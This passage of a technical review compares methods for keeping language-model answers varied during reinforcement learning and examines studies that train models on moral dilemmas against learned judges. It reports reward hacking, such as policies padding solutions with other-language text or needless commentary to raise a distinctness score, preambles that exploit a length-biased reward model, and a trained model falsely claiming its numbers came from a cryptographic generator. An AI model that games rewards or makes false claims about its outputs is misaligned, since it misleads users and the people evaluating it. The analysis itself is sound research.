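| FlowRL, κ = 15 | κ | 59, 35, 6, 0 | 26, 71, 3, 0 |
| MARA, τ = 0.8, β = 0.1 | a threshold and β | 33, 33, 33, 0 | 33, 33, 33, 0 |
| Inverse scaling | which answers count as the same | 33, 33, 33, 0 | 32, 36, 32, 0 |

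MARA and inverse scaling come closest to keeping all three good answers in both columns, but they also require the most from the developer. In mathematics, the threshold is obvious and a program can compare final answers. A request for advice has no answer key to show which threshold is right. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 would change MARA's equal thirds in the last column to 37%, 60% and 4%, the same as under the ordinary reverse-KL penalty.

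Most of the tests used mathematics, code, puzzles or molecules, where a program can check or calculate the reward. The exceptions are MARA's chat experiment, QEMPO's results on MT-Bench, preference matching, and a study of FlowRL on moral reasoning. There is least evidence for open-ended requests, where learned evaluators are most needed.

Every target also depends on the evaluator's scores. If a judge wrongly gives D a score of 1, an ordinary KL penalty leaves D at its original 15%, while MARA and inverse scaling raise it to 25%. Suppose instead C is a defensible minority view and the judge gives it only 0.3 because it is unusual. Inverse scaling would still produce C 13% of the time, but MARA with the settings in the table would produce it about once in 22,000 samples.

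## Rewarding difference between answers, and recovering variety after training

Inverse probability scaling needs a way to decide which answers count as the same. A learned classifier can do this during training, so that an answer's reward depends partly on the other answers in its group.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call their method Darling. The policy samples eight answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores each one. A classifier, trained on people's judgements of whether two answers say the same thing, then sorts the eight into groups. An answer's distinctness is the share of the other $n-1$ answers that differ from it in meaning:

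$$d_i = \frac{\text{number of other answers with a different meaning}}{n-1}$$

Darling multiplies this by the quality score, and a GRPO-style update reinforces answers whose product is above the group's average. The table shows the calculation for four answers to the user who broke a friend's vase. Darling leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so each advantage is the answer's product minus the group's average.

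| Answer | Quality | Distinctness | Product | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell her the truth today" | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.225 | +0.075 |
| "Confess at once" | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.225 | +0.075 |
| "Replace the vase, then tell her" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.125 | +0.275 |
| A reply about the history of glass | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.575 | −0.425 |

With quality alone, the two confessions gain most. With the product, the third answer gains most, and the irrelevant reply still loses probability.

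Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chat prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval, a general test of chat models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged creative writing. A separate classifier counted distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many good answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing rating | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
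| with GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| with Darling | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| with Darling | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

The counts in the last column are not fully independent of the reward, because the classifier that counted the answers was trained on the same human annotations as the reward classifier. Darling's own classifier agreed with people on 78% of held-out pairs. The gain also depended on leaving out the division by the standard deviation. With the division, the smaller model averaged only 3.35 distinct answers. Removing the division from ordinary GRPO raised the count only from 2.08 to 2.28, so the distinctness reward was needed too.

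For competition mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and a second classifier, trained on labels from Llama-3.3-70B, judged whether two solutions used different strategies. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way solved 26.9% of problems on the first attempt and 61.0% within 128 attempts, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% after GRPO. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 36.1% and 70.2% across the four tests, compared with 32.2% and 60.0% after GRPO.

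### Adding and multiplying

Adding quality and difference, as in $r_i + \lambda d_i$, lets an answer make up for poor quality by being unusual, whereas multiplying them gives no reward to an answer with zero quality, however unusual it is.

The product and the sum also favour different policies. An answer that the policy gives with probability $p$ has an average distinctness of $1-p$. In large groups with no KL penalty, training on the product therefore settles when $r(1-p)$ is the same for every answer the policy still gives. For the earlier answers A, B, C and D, with scores of 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0, the resulting probabilities are 31%, 38%, 31% and 0%, close to the result of inverse probability scaling. With scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, training on the sum also removes D if the weight $\lambda$ is below 3, but at $\lambda = 10$ the policy gives D 17.5% of the time.

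Multiplying quality by distinctness protects quality less well when a question has only one good answer. If that answer scores 1 and a mediocre alternative scores 0.3, their products are equal when the policy gives the mediocre answer 23% of the time. The method also needs quality scores with a meaningful zero, as inverse probability scaling does. If a reward model gives two poor answers −1 each, multiplying by distinctness gives the more unusual one a lower reward.

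Li and colleagues found that adding quality and distinctness, after putting them on the same scale, worked nearly as well as multiplying them. The sum produced 5.23 distinct answers and an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.2%, compared with 5.49 and 55.2% for the product. They preferred multiplication largely because it has no weight to tune.

### Superficial differences

A policy can exploit a distinctness score just as it can exploit a quality score. Li and colleagues tried replacing the classifier's measure of distinctness with the share of an answer's four-token sequences that appeared in no other answer in the group.

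Suppose a correct solution contains 100 such runs, 20 of them unique, so its distinctness is 0.2. If the policy adds 100 unique runs of needless commentary, 120 of 200 are unique and the distinctness rises to 0.6. The reward triples although the solution is the same. In the mathematics experiment, the policy learned to do much the same thing, writing passages in other languages or following the final answer with reflections on how hard the problem was and what it had learned. First-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary GRPO.

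On chat prompts, the same word count gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.8%, almost as high as Darling's, but only 3.59 distinct answers.

The classifier is harder to exploit, but some of Darling's published samples show problems too. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the original 70B model answered 53 four times. After training with Darling, it answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of the four replies falsely stated that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator. When a user asked for one shop that sells wallets and no explanation, the original model answered "Amazon" every time. The trained model named three different shops in four replies, which is more useful, but it justified each choice at length. Li and colleagues count two recommendations of the same shop as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, but that difference doesn't matter to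 a user who wanted only a name.

### Rare good answers as training pairs

Developers can also reward variety by changing which examples they train on, without changing the training objective. DPO usually contrasts the highest-scoring answer in a pool with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which instead contrasts a rare good answer with a common bad one.

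A threshold $\rho$ sets which answers count as good or bad. If the scores in a pool run from 2 to 12 and $\rho$ is 30%, answers that score at least 9 are good and answers that score at most 5 are bad. The method picks the most unusual good answer and the least unusual bad one. It can measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, by how common its words are, or by asking a language model.

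In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. A program checked only the format, so every valid answer received the same score. The original model named more than 10% of its people Astrid. The table gives the share of unique values among valid answers, averaged over the three attributes, for 10,000 samples.

| Model | Unique values | Valid format |
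|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, new samples during training | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO, new samples during training | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The second experiment asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. DivPO with $\rho = 30\%$ was 74.6% more varied than DPO, measured by unique words, and its quality was 6.4% lower. The paper's abstract calls this an increase in story diversity, but the figure is for the five-word lists. When the original Llama model turned those lists into one-paragraph stories, DivPO's stories contained only 15% more unique words than DPO's. The reward model ArmoRM both chose the training pairs and judged the quality of the results, so an error in ArmoRM would not show up as lower quality.

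Li and colleagues also tested DivPO on their chat prompts. The model trained with it gave 4.34 distinct answers, more than twice as many as with GRPO but fewer than the untrained model's 5.28.

### Pairwise judgements with a reward for spread

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, trained three small Qwen models to play characters. Their method pairs the eight answers in a group at random, and a language model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped. If the two verdicts disagree, the method drops the pair from the update. Otherwise the winner gets a positive reward, which is larger for shorter answers, and the loser gets a negative one.

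The method then adds a diversity reward. It splits the answers into subgroups and measures how far each answer's embedding lies from the subgroup's average. The farthest answer gets 1 and the nearest gets 0. If the answers are all very close together, none gets a diversity reward. This avoids rewarding trivial differences, but it also means that the reward doesn't encourage variety in a fully collapsed group.

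The table shows the average number of clusters of similar meaning.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Pairwise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

The pairwise method avoided between 22% and 37% of the loss that GRPO caused. A language model graded single replies from 0 to 5, and a reward model called BaichuanCharRM graded longer conversations. All three models scored higher for staying in character with the pairwise method than with GRPO, but two of them scored lower on general answer quality than they had before training.

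When Cao and colleagues kept the diversity reward but replaced the pairwise judgements with ordinary scores, the 3B model produced 7.67 clusters, more than twice as many as before training. But its score for staying in character fell from 4.99 to 4.22. A high cluster count can therefore be a sign that the model is no longer following the task as closely.

The pairwise method added some variety in one published example, in which researchers asked a model playing an emperor which behaviour counts as immoral. After GRPO, the model's three replies were short and all condemned theft of public property and deceit within the family. With the pairwise method, the replies were much longer and also discussed greed, jealousy and contempt for the law, but two of the three still described deceit as the worst offence.

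### One model with several numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains a model to give different answers when its instructions assign it different numbered roles. An instruction such as "You are role 3" says nothing about what the role should be like. During training, six roles answer the same prompt, and each answer earns a diversity reward based on its distance from the most similar other answer:

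$$d_i = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

One outlier cannot earn this reward for the whole group, because five similar answers still have close neighbours.

The diversity reward is paid only to answers that pass a quality threshold. To set it, a reward model scores five answers from the original model, and the threshold is

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar s)$$

where $\bar s$ is their average score. If the scores range from 2 to 8 with an average of 5, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. An answer below the original model's average can therefore still earn the bonus. Further penalties discourage excessive length, a change of language and mentions of the role number.

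These penalties address real exploits. Without the language penalty, the policy sometimes raised its diversity by mixing languages. The reward model also favoured long answers, and a policy based on GLM-4-9B learned to open its replies with needless preambles. Removing the preambles raised the policy's quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30.

The table compares methods on Qwen3-8B without written-out reasoning. The first column uses held-out prompts from the *Artificial Hivemind* collection, and the quality column gives NoveltyBench's own score.

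| Model | Vendi score, *Hivemind* prompts | Vendi score, NoveltyBench | Quality, NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.83 | 2.36 | 4.58 |
| Darling, original recipe | 2.15 | 3.11 | 4.00 |
| DivPO | 2.86 | 3.58 | 4.87 |
| MoDA | 4.40 | 4.19 | 5.47 |

With written-out reasoning, MoDA's Vendi score on NoveltyBench rose from 2.67 before training to 7.63 after, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Variety hardly increased on a task that involved proposing plausible future research papers.

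For the *Hivemind* prompts, *Forty Shades of Blue* reports quality as average accuracy on seven standard tests, such as school mathematics, with the roles switched off. The average rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, so the training did not damage ordinary use. But these tests do not measure the quality of the varied answers.

The paper also tested a weighted sum of quality and diversity. A weight of 1 increased variety only modestly, while weights of 10 and 100 increased it much more but reduced accuracy when the roles were on. This matches the calculation for the four answers, where a large weight brought the bad answer back.

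In one sample from the paper, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times when asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contain the word "night", and some of these fit the request less well than the original answer did.

### Temperature

Users of a finished model can try to get more variety without training it. The oldest way is to raise the temperature $T$, which changes the probability of each possible next token to

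$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A sampling temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures shift probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, whether or not those tokens make sense.

Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99%, and 1,000 senseless ones share the remaining 1% equally. At $T = 1.2$, the senseless tokens together get 6%, and at $T = 1.5$ they get 32%. A single bad token can ruin the rest of an answer, so long texts are affected most. If a model has strongly collapsed, the temperature needed to bring back a second good answer may be far above the one at which its text becomes incoherent. Jang and colleagues' estimate of a temperature of 17 for a 70/30 split is an extreme case.

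Lanchantin and colleagues saw quality drop sharply when they generated the invented people at a higher temperature. Li and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and the policies trained with GRPO did not match those trained with Darling in both quality and variety at any setting. Some users are also losing the option to change the temperature. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Gacha Decoding* that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 do not let users change it when reasoning mode is on.

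### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy for typicality bias, changes the prompt instead. The user asks the model for five answers, each with a probability, chosen at random from the full range of possible answers. In a variant, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 10%, and lowering this limit produces more unusual answers.

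The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. If asked for a joke, it gives one stock joke, but if asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives a list, which can resemble the range of jokes it learned before further training. In support of this, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe distributions it could not sample from.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced text 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. When Zhang and colleagues used it to ask Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states, the probabilities the model generated, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text (KL divergence 0.12). Direct requests repeatedly produced a few states, such as California and Texas.

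It is less clear that asking for probabilities helps. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked better than asking for a plain list, but later tests have not consistently found this. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for up to 100 answers with probabilities, and 92.4% when asked for a plain list. For GPT-4o, the figures were 87.2% and 92.8%. Geng and colleagues also found that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling. They suggest this is because they tuned the length of the lists and drew up to 512 answers per prompt, far more than earlier studies did. Most of the benefit may come from having earlier answers in the context, which lets the model avoid repeating them.

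A single list of good answers becomes repetitive if it gets too long, and separate lists tend to resemble each other. Gacha Decoding, Geng and colleagues' own method, addresses this by using a random number generator to make choices. For a story, the model first names the decisions it has to make, such as the setting and the narrator. It lists options for the first decision, the generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next decision based on that choice. After the last decision, the model writes the story.

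Gacha Decoding produced answers 7.1 times as varied as direct requests did on open-ended chat prompts, with 256 answers per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8. The measure ignored any answer that a language-model judge scored below 95% of the average quality of direct answers. Gacha Decoding needed about 55 answers to match the variety of 256 answers from plain lists, but that comparison counts only finished answers, and each Gacha answer also requires several rounds of planning. The gains grew as models got better at following instructions, even though the same models' answers to direct requests became less varied.

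### How much variety prompting recovers

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the raw model's variety. If a different prompt gets an answer from a model, the model can still write it, so much of the apparent loss is in which answers the model gives by default. In an example from Gacha Decoding, Claude was asked for a horror story about a flat in Singapore and wrote some stories in the second person, which none of the other methods produced.

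Other evidence suggests that prompting alone does not recover all the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of finished models with the same layers from before their further training. With the same verbalized-sampling prompt, the restored models gave a wider range of correct answers than the unmodified ones in all three model families tested, and precision stayed high.

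Prompting at the time of use also comes too late to help training. If a policy's samples are nearly identical during reinforcement learning, there are few differences for the evaluator to score. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name, therefore trains a model to vary its answers on demand before reinforcement learning begins. In mathematics and code, this avoided the collapse that followed ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

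Recovered variety may not have the right proportions. Gacha Decoding picks evenly from the options the model lists, so a view held by one person in a hundred is as likely to be picked as one held by half the population, if both are listed. This suits a writer looking for ideas, but a user who wants to know how opinion divides would also need accurate probabilities.

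## Experiments that train models on moral questions against learned evaluators

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, tested whether methods that keep several good answers have an advantage on moral dilemmas, because people can often defend several answers to the same dilemma. They found no such advantage. How much that result means depends on the benchmark they trained on and on the judge that applied it.

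### Dilemmas graded on their reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In some, a person wants advice, for example on whether to force down a bad meal that a friend cooked with care. In others, an AI agent must decide on its own, for example, whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma and 23,018 in total. A second expert reviewed each rubric. The criteria grade the reasoning instead of checking for one correct verdict. They cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, weighs the considerations against each other, helps the person act, and avoids harmful advice. Weights run from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically harmful one.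 A perfect answer meets every positive criterion and no negative one, so the score is the share of the total weight that the answer gets right:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\,c_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

As before, $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ met and 0 if not.

If the rubrics work as intended, a well-argued answer should score about the same whichever action it recommends. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for both sides of 30 dilemmas. One group argued for a randomly assigned conclusion and the other for the opposite one. The two groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain.

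This test could not have detected a bias toward one action within a single dilemma. Suppose every rubric gave 0.7 to an argument for one action and 0.4 to an equally good argument for the other. Since chance decided which group argued for the favoured action, both groups would average about 0.55. But a policy trained on those rubrics would learn to recommend the favoured action in every dilemma.

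A smaller set, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 scenarios in which the model must reason within one of five ethical theories. These include Kantian deontology, which judges acts by duties, and Benthamite utilitarianism, which judges them by the happiness they produce.

### Four reward maximisers and FlowRL

Zhang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer these dilemmas. Grading every sample with GPT-5 would have cost too much, so they built a cheaper judge. They collected answers from many existing models, had GPT-5 grade them against the rubrics, and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base to reproduce the grades. The judge's agreement with GPT-5 was 87% on the public part of MoReBench and 69% on the Theory part.

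Their reward treats faults differently from MoReBench's own score. It normalises the positive and negative criteria separately and subtracts one from the other:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j} \;-\; \frac{\sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,c_j}{\sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|}$$

For a rubric with 21 criteria of weight +2 and two of weight −3, missing one good point lowers MoReBench's score by 0.04, and committing one fault lowers it by 0.06. Under this reward, the missed point lowers the total by 0.05 and the fault lowers it by 0.50, as much as missing ten good points. Such a reward may favour cautious answers, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

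The experiments compared FlowRL, which aims to sample answers in proportion to a function of their reward, with four methods that maximise average reward. PPO and GRPO are the standard algorithms described earlier. REINFORCE++ normalises advantages over a whole batch, and DAPO modifies GRPO's clipping and its choice of prompts. The table gives the score of a single sampled answer.

| Method | Qwen, public | Qwen, Theory | Llama, public | Llama, Theory |
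|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

DAPO won every comparison, but FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in all four columns and REINFORCE++ in three. On Qwen's public score, the four reward maximisers differ from one another by up to 0.16, more than twice DAPO's lead over FlowRL. The details of the algorithm therefore seem to matter at least as much as whether it maximises reward or matches a distribution.

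DAPO is also a poor example of a method that does nothing to preserve diversity. Its developers loosened the upper clipping limit to stop entropy from collapsing, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. FlowRL targets the same kind of distribution as an ordinary KL penalty, so it is a weak example of a method that preserves diversity.

### What an average score leaves out

Zhang and colleagues define diversity as finding a varied set of high-reward solutions to the same problem, but their scores do not measure this. They report the score of one answer and the average score of eight, and they interpret FlowRL's failure to do better on the average as a sign that its diversity brings no benefit. Both figures estimate the policy's expected score, and averaging eight answers only makes the estimate less noisy. An average score cannot reveal collapse, and it is also what reward maximisers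 aim to raise.

To examine variety directly, Zhang and colleagues took 500 high-scoring responses to each of several questions and converted them to vectors with a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They plotted the vectors in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. In the six cases they show, responses to mathematics problems formed several separate clusters, while responses to moral dilemmas gathered in one region. They conclude that high-scoring moral answers are more concentrated than high-scoring mathematical ones, which would explain why FlowRL had little to gain.

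The maps are suggestive, but t-SNE distorts distances and densities, so the spread of points doesn't reliably measure how varied the responses are. A mean embedding distance or a Vendi score over all the questions would have been more informative. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 also ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces, so unless the researchers changed that setting, long answers with similar openings would look alike even if they ended in different recommendations. The paper also doesn't specify which model wrote the 500 responses. If that model's responses had already become less varied, they would form a tight cluster whatever the judge rewarded.

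### Whether the concentration comes from the rubric

The concentration is visible in one example published by Zhang and colleagues, which shows two answers each from models trained with FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. In the example, a brand gives a fashion blogger an unreleased dress and offers career opportunities in exchange for a positive review, but the dress is poor. All six answers analyse the situation, list the pros and cons of both options, and recommend writing an honest but constructive review and contacting the brand privately.

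Perhaps the compromise is the best advice. The rubric could also produce this pattern by itself, because it gives credit for naming many considerations, weighing both sides and proposing practical steps. An answer based on one principle, with no compromise, may be just as defensible but would meet fewer criteria. The untrained models' answers would have helped separate these explanations by showing whether the compromise was already the usual answer before training.

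*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) provides independent evidence that MoReBench's rubrics are too narrow. The benchmark's instructions told experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public part against this rule and rewrite those that failed, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. They changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. The same answers from 13 models averaged 70.9 on the original rubrics and 89.3 on the revised ones.

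Zhang and colleagues used MoReBench's expert-written rubrics, so training could reward the policy for following one author's line of argument. Many of the original criteria combined several demands, such as that a solution be both "suitable and humane", or required a point to be made in a particular form.

Zhu and Lazar's result doesn't show how much looser rubrics would reduce the concentration. Almost any loosening of the criteria raises scores, and they did not test whether the revised rubrics gave equal credit to a wider range of positions. The revision also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 11.7 points to 7.6, so a policy trained on the revised rubrics might get a weaker signal about quality.

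Models also wrote their own rubrics. On the 100 dilemmas where the human rubrics seemed to contain the most points that the models had missed, the models' rubrics still contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the human ones. A rubric of 20 or 30 criteria therefore covers only some of what someone might reasonably raise, and training gives no credit for the rest.

### The judge behind the final scores

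The first version of the paper does not name the judge that produced the final scores. It describes GPT-5 as MoReBench's standard judge and the small judge as a substitute for training, which might suggest that GPT-5 graded the results. But Chiu and colleagues used GPT-oss-120b for their main results, because GPT-5 was only slightly more accurate and cost about 80 times as much.

The later version, *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* (ICML, 2026), is clearer, because its abstract describes a shared training and evaluation pipeline built on the distilled local judge. The scores in the table therefore probably come from the same judge that supplied the rewards, and part of the gain may come from answers that exploit the judge's mistakes, as happened when Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a weak judge.

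The risk is greatest on the Theory part, where DAPO raised Qwen's score from 0.45 to 0.76 under a judge that agreed with GPT-5 only 69% of the time. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time if half of the criteria were met. Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement before they trained the policies, and the trained policies' answers may differ from those the judge learned to grade. An evaluation by GPT-5 or human experts would have shown how much of the improvement was real.

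Answer length may also inflate scores, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore also report scores corrected for length. Zhang and colleagues do not, although rubric training can make answers much longer, as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

The ICML version draws a narrower conclusion, which is much easier to defend than the first version's claim about alignment in general. Its abstract states that the results "do not imply that diversity is unimportant in alignment" and that the need for methods that preserve diversity should be "established empirically from the evaluator-induced reward landscape". FlowRL did not earn a higher average reward than the best reward maximiser on these rubrics and under this judge. The experiment does not show how many defensible answers each method kept.

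### A policy that judges its own arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded good argumentation in general instead of using rubrics written for single dilemmas, hoping that a model that argues better would also judge better. For training material, they used a language model to extract conflicts between two duties from four classic novels. A logic solver then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, which left 156 dilemmas.

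The policy, a small Gemma 4 model, wrote eight answers to each prompt, arguing from one of five assigned ethical theories. The same model then compared every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The model's overall preferences became the reward.

The researchers tested the trained policy on three outside benchmarks:

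| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy's verdicts became more consistent, but its judgement did not improve on the other three measures. The policy itself graded the framing test, but the increase in consistency also appeared when a larger, frozen model regraded the same answers. The losses on the other measures are small, and each version of the training ran only once, but two variants of the method both made the verdicts more consistent without improving judgement.

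Part of the gain in consistency may be a form of narrowing. Suppose that the order of the options has no effect and that the model picks one of the two options with probability $p$ each time. Two independently sampled verdicts then differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Raising $p$ from 92% to 97% lowers this from about 15% to about 6%. If each verdict in the test came from a single sample, a policy that had merely become more likely to pick its usual side of each dilemma would show the same improvement.

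The policy's style also converged. Its answers used words such as "must" and "should" much more often, and most of the changes in style went the same way under all five ethical theories. Kantian vocabulary even became rarer in answers to Kantian prompts, falling from 21.9 to 18.9 words per 1,000. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the judge's preferences predicted much of this shift. The reward was meant for good argument, but it partly favored answers that sounded decisive, and words of obligation were the most strongly rewarded feature.

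### Clear-cut cases with one right label

In the ETHICS dataset, by contrast, each question has one correct label, so settling on one answer is not a fault. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, collected more than 130,000 short examples under five headings: justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. They excluded ambiguous dilemmas from the main dataset and discarded examples on which crowdworkers disagreed. A model might have to decide whether a dog being sick is a good reason to refuse a request to walk it.

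In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) used this dataset to train Flan-T5-XL, first by fine-tuning it on labelled examples and then by applying PPO with one of two evaluators. In the distilled version, a 410-million-parameter reward model was trained on Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices between written justifications. In the direct version, the language model GPT-OSS supplied the reward itself. The table shows the share of answers that matched the dataset's labels.

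| Heading | Base model | Fine-tuned | Distilled reward | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |
| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |

Fine-tuning helped under every heading except deontology. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was back near the base model's level almost everywhere.

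The utilitarian figure of 96.9% is not evidence of moral learning, because the position of a scenario revealed the answer. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues noticed this and exclude the result when they compare the five headings. The format of the data is a more likely cause than bias among the human annotators, which is their explanation. According to Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, the first scenario in each pair is supposed to be the more pleasant one, so a model that sees both in their original order can learn to choose the first. Hendrycks and colleagues had models score each scenario separately, so the order could not help. Near-perfect agreement with the utilitarian labels would be suspicious even without this problem, because Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as philosophers, disagreed with 19% of the labels in a sample of 100.

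The rise in virtue ethics from 55% to 79% may be misleading too. Each scenario comes with five character traits, only one of which fits, and the model must accept or reject each one separately. Unless the researchers rebalanced the examples, a model that always answered "no" would be right about 80% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this problem by giving credit only when a model classified all five traits for a scenario correctly.

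Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues suspect that reward hacking caused the decline after fine-tuning. Both evaluators gave low scores, between 0 and 0.3, even to good justifications. The researchers suggest that the policy may have learned to give generic answers like the base model's because those received more reward.

Their own comparisons don't support reward hacking as the explanation. Reward hacking raises the evaluator's score, yet the distilled reward models scored the final policy's justifications above the fine-tuned model's in only 15% to 49% of cases. They also scored the fine-tuned model's justifications above the base model's in 69% to 83% of cases, so reverting to the base model's style should have lowered the reward. Uniformly low scores would not normally cause the decline either, because PPO responds to differences between scores, not their level. The results look more like a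 failure to optimise the reward than exploitation of it. The comparisons are weaker evidence about the direct version, because GPT-OSS did not make them.

Some of the reward models may also have learned the wrong preference. The reward model for justice favoured the justification labelled as better in only 6.25% of test pairs, which the paper reports as an accuracy of 93.75%. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues inverted this result, and a similar one for virtue ethics, because the texts labelled as worse turned out to be more detailed. Wrong preferences cannot explain the whole failure, since accuracy on commonsense morality also fell back, even though the reward model there ranked 86% of pairs as labelled.

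### Training towards a named moral framework

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used GRPO to make a model follow one chosen framework: utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics. They took 680 ambiguous dilemmas with two possible actions and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which action each framework would favour. They kept only the dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed, then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 119 of these and tested it on 50 others, with a prompt that named no framework.

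In this study, a program rather than a learned evaluator scored the policy's answers. It extracted the chosen action and gave 3 points if the action matched Claude's label, −1 if it did not, and −3 if the choice was unclear. It added 0.3 points for each word from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points. An and Du point out that keyword points can never make up for choosing the wrong action. But when all four answers in a GRPO group choose the same action, only their keyword points can differ, so the update rewards only the use of listed words.

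The researchers measured success by an alignment score. For each framework $f$, they computed $s_f$, roughly the share of dilemmas in which the model chose that framework's action, and then converted the three shares into numbers that add up to 1:

$$\tilde s_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s_{f'}/\tau}}$$

Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964, and deontological training raised the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics did not improve on the starting score of 0.586.

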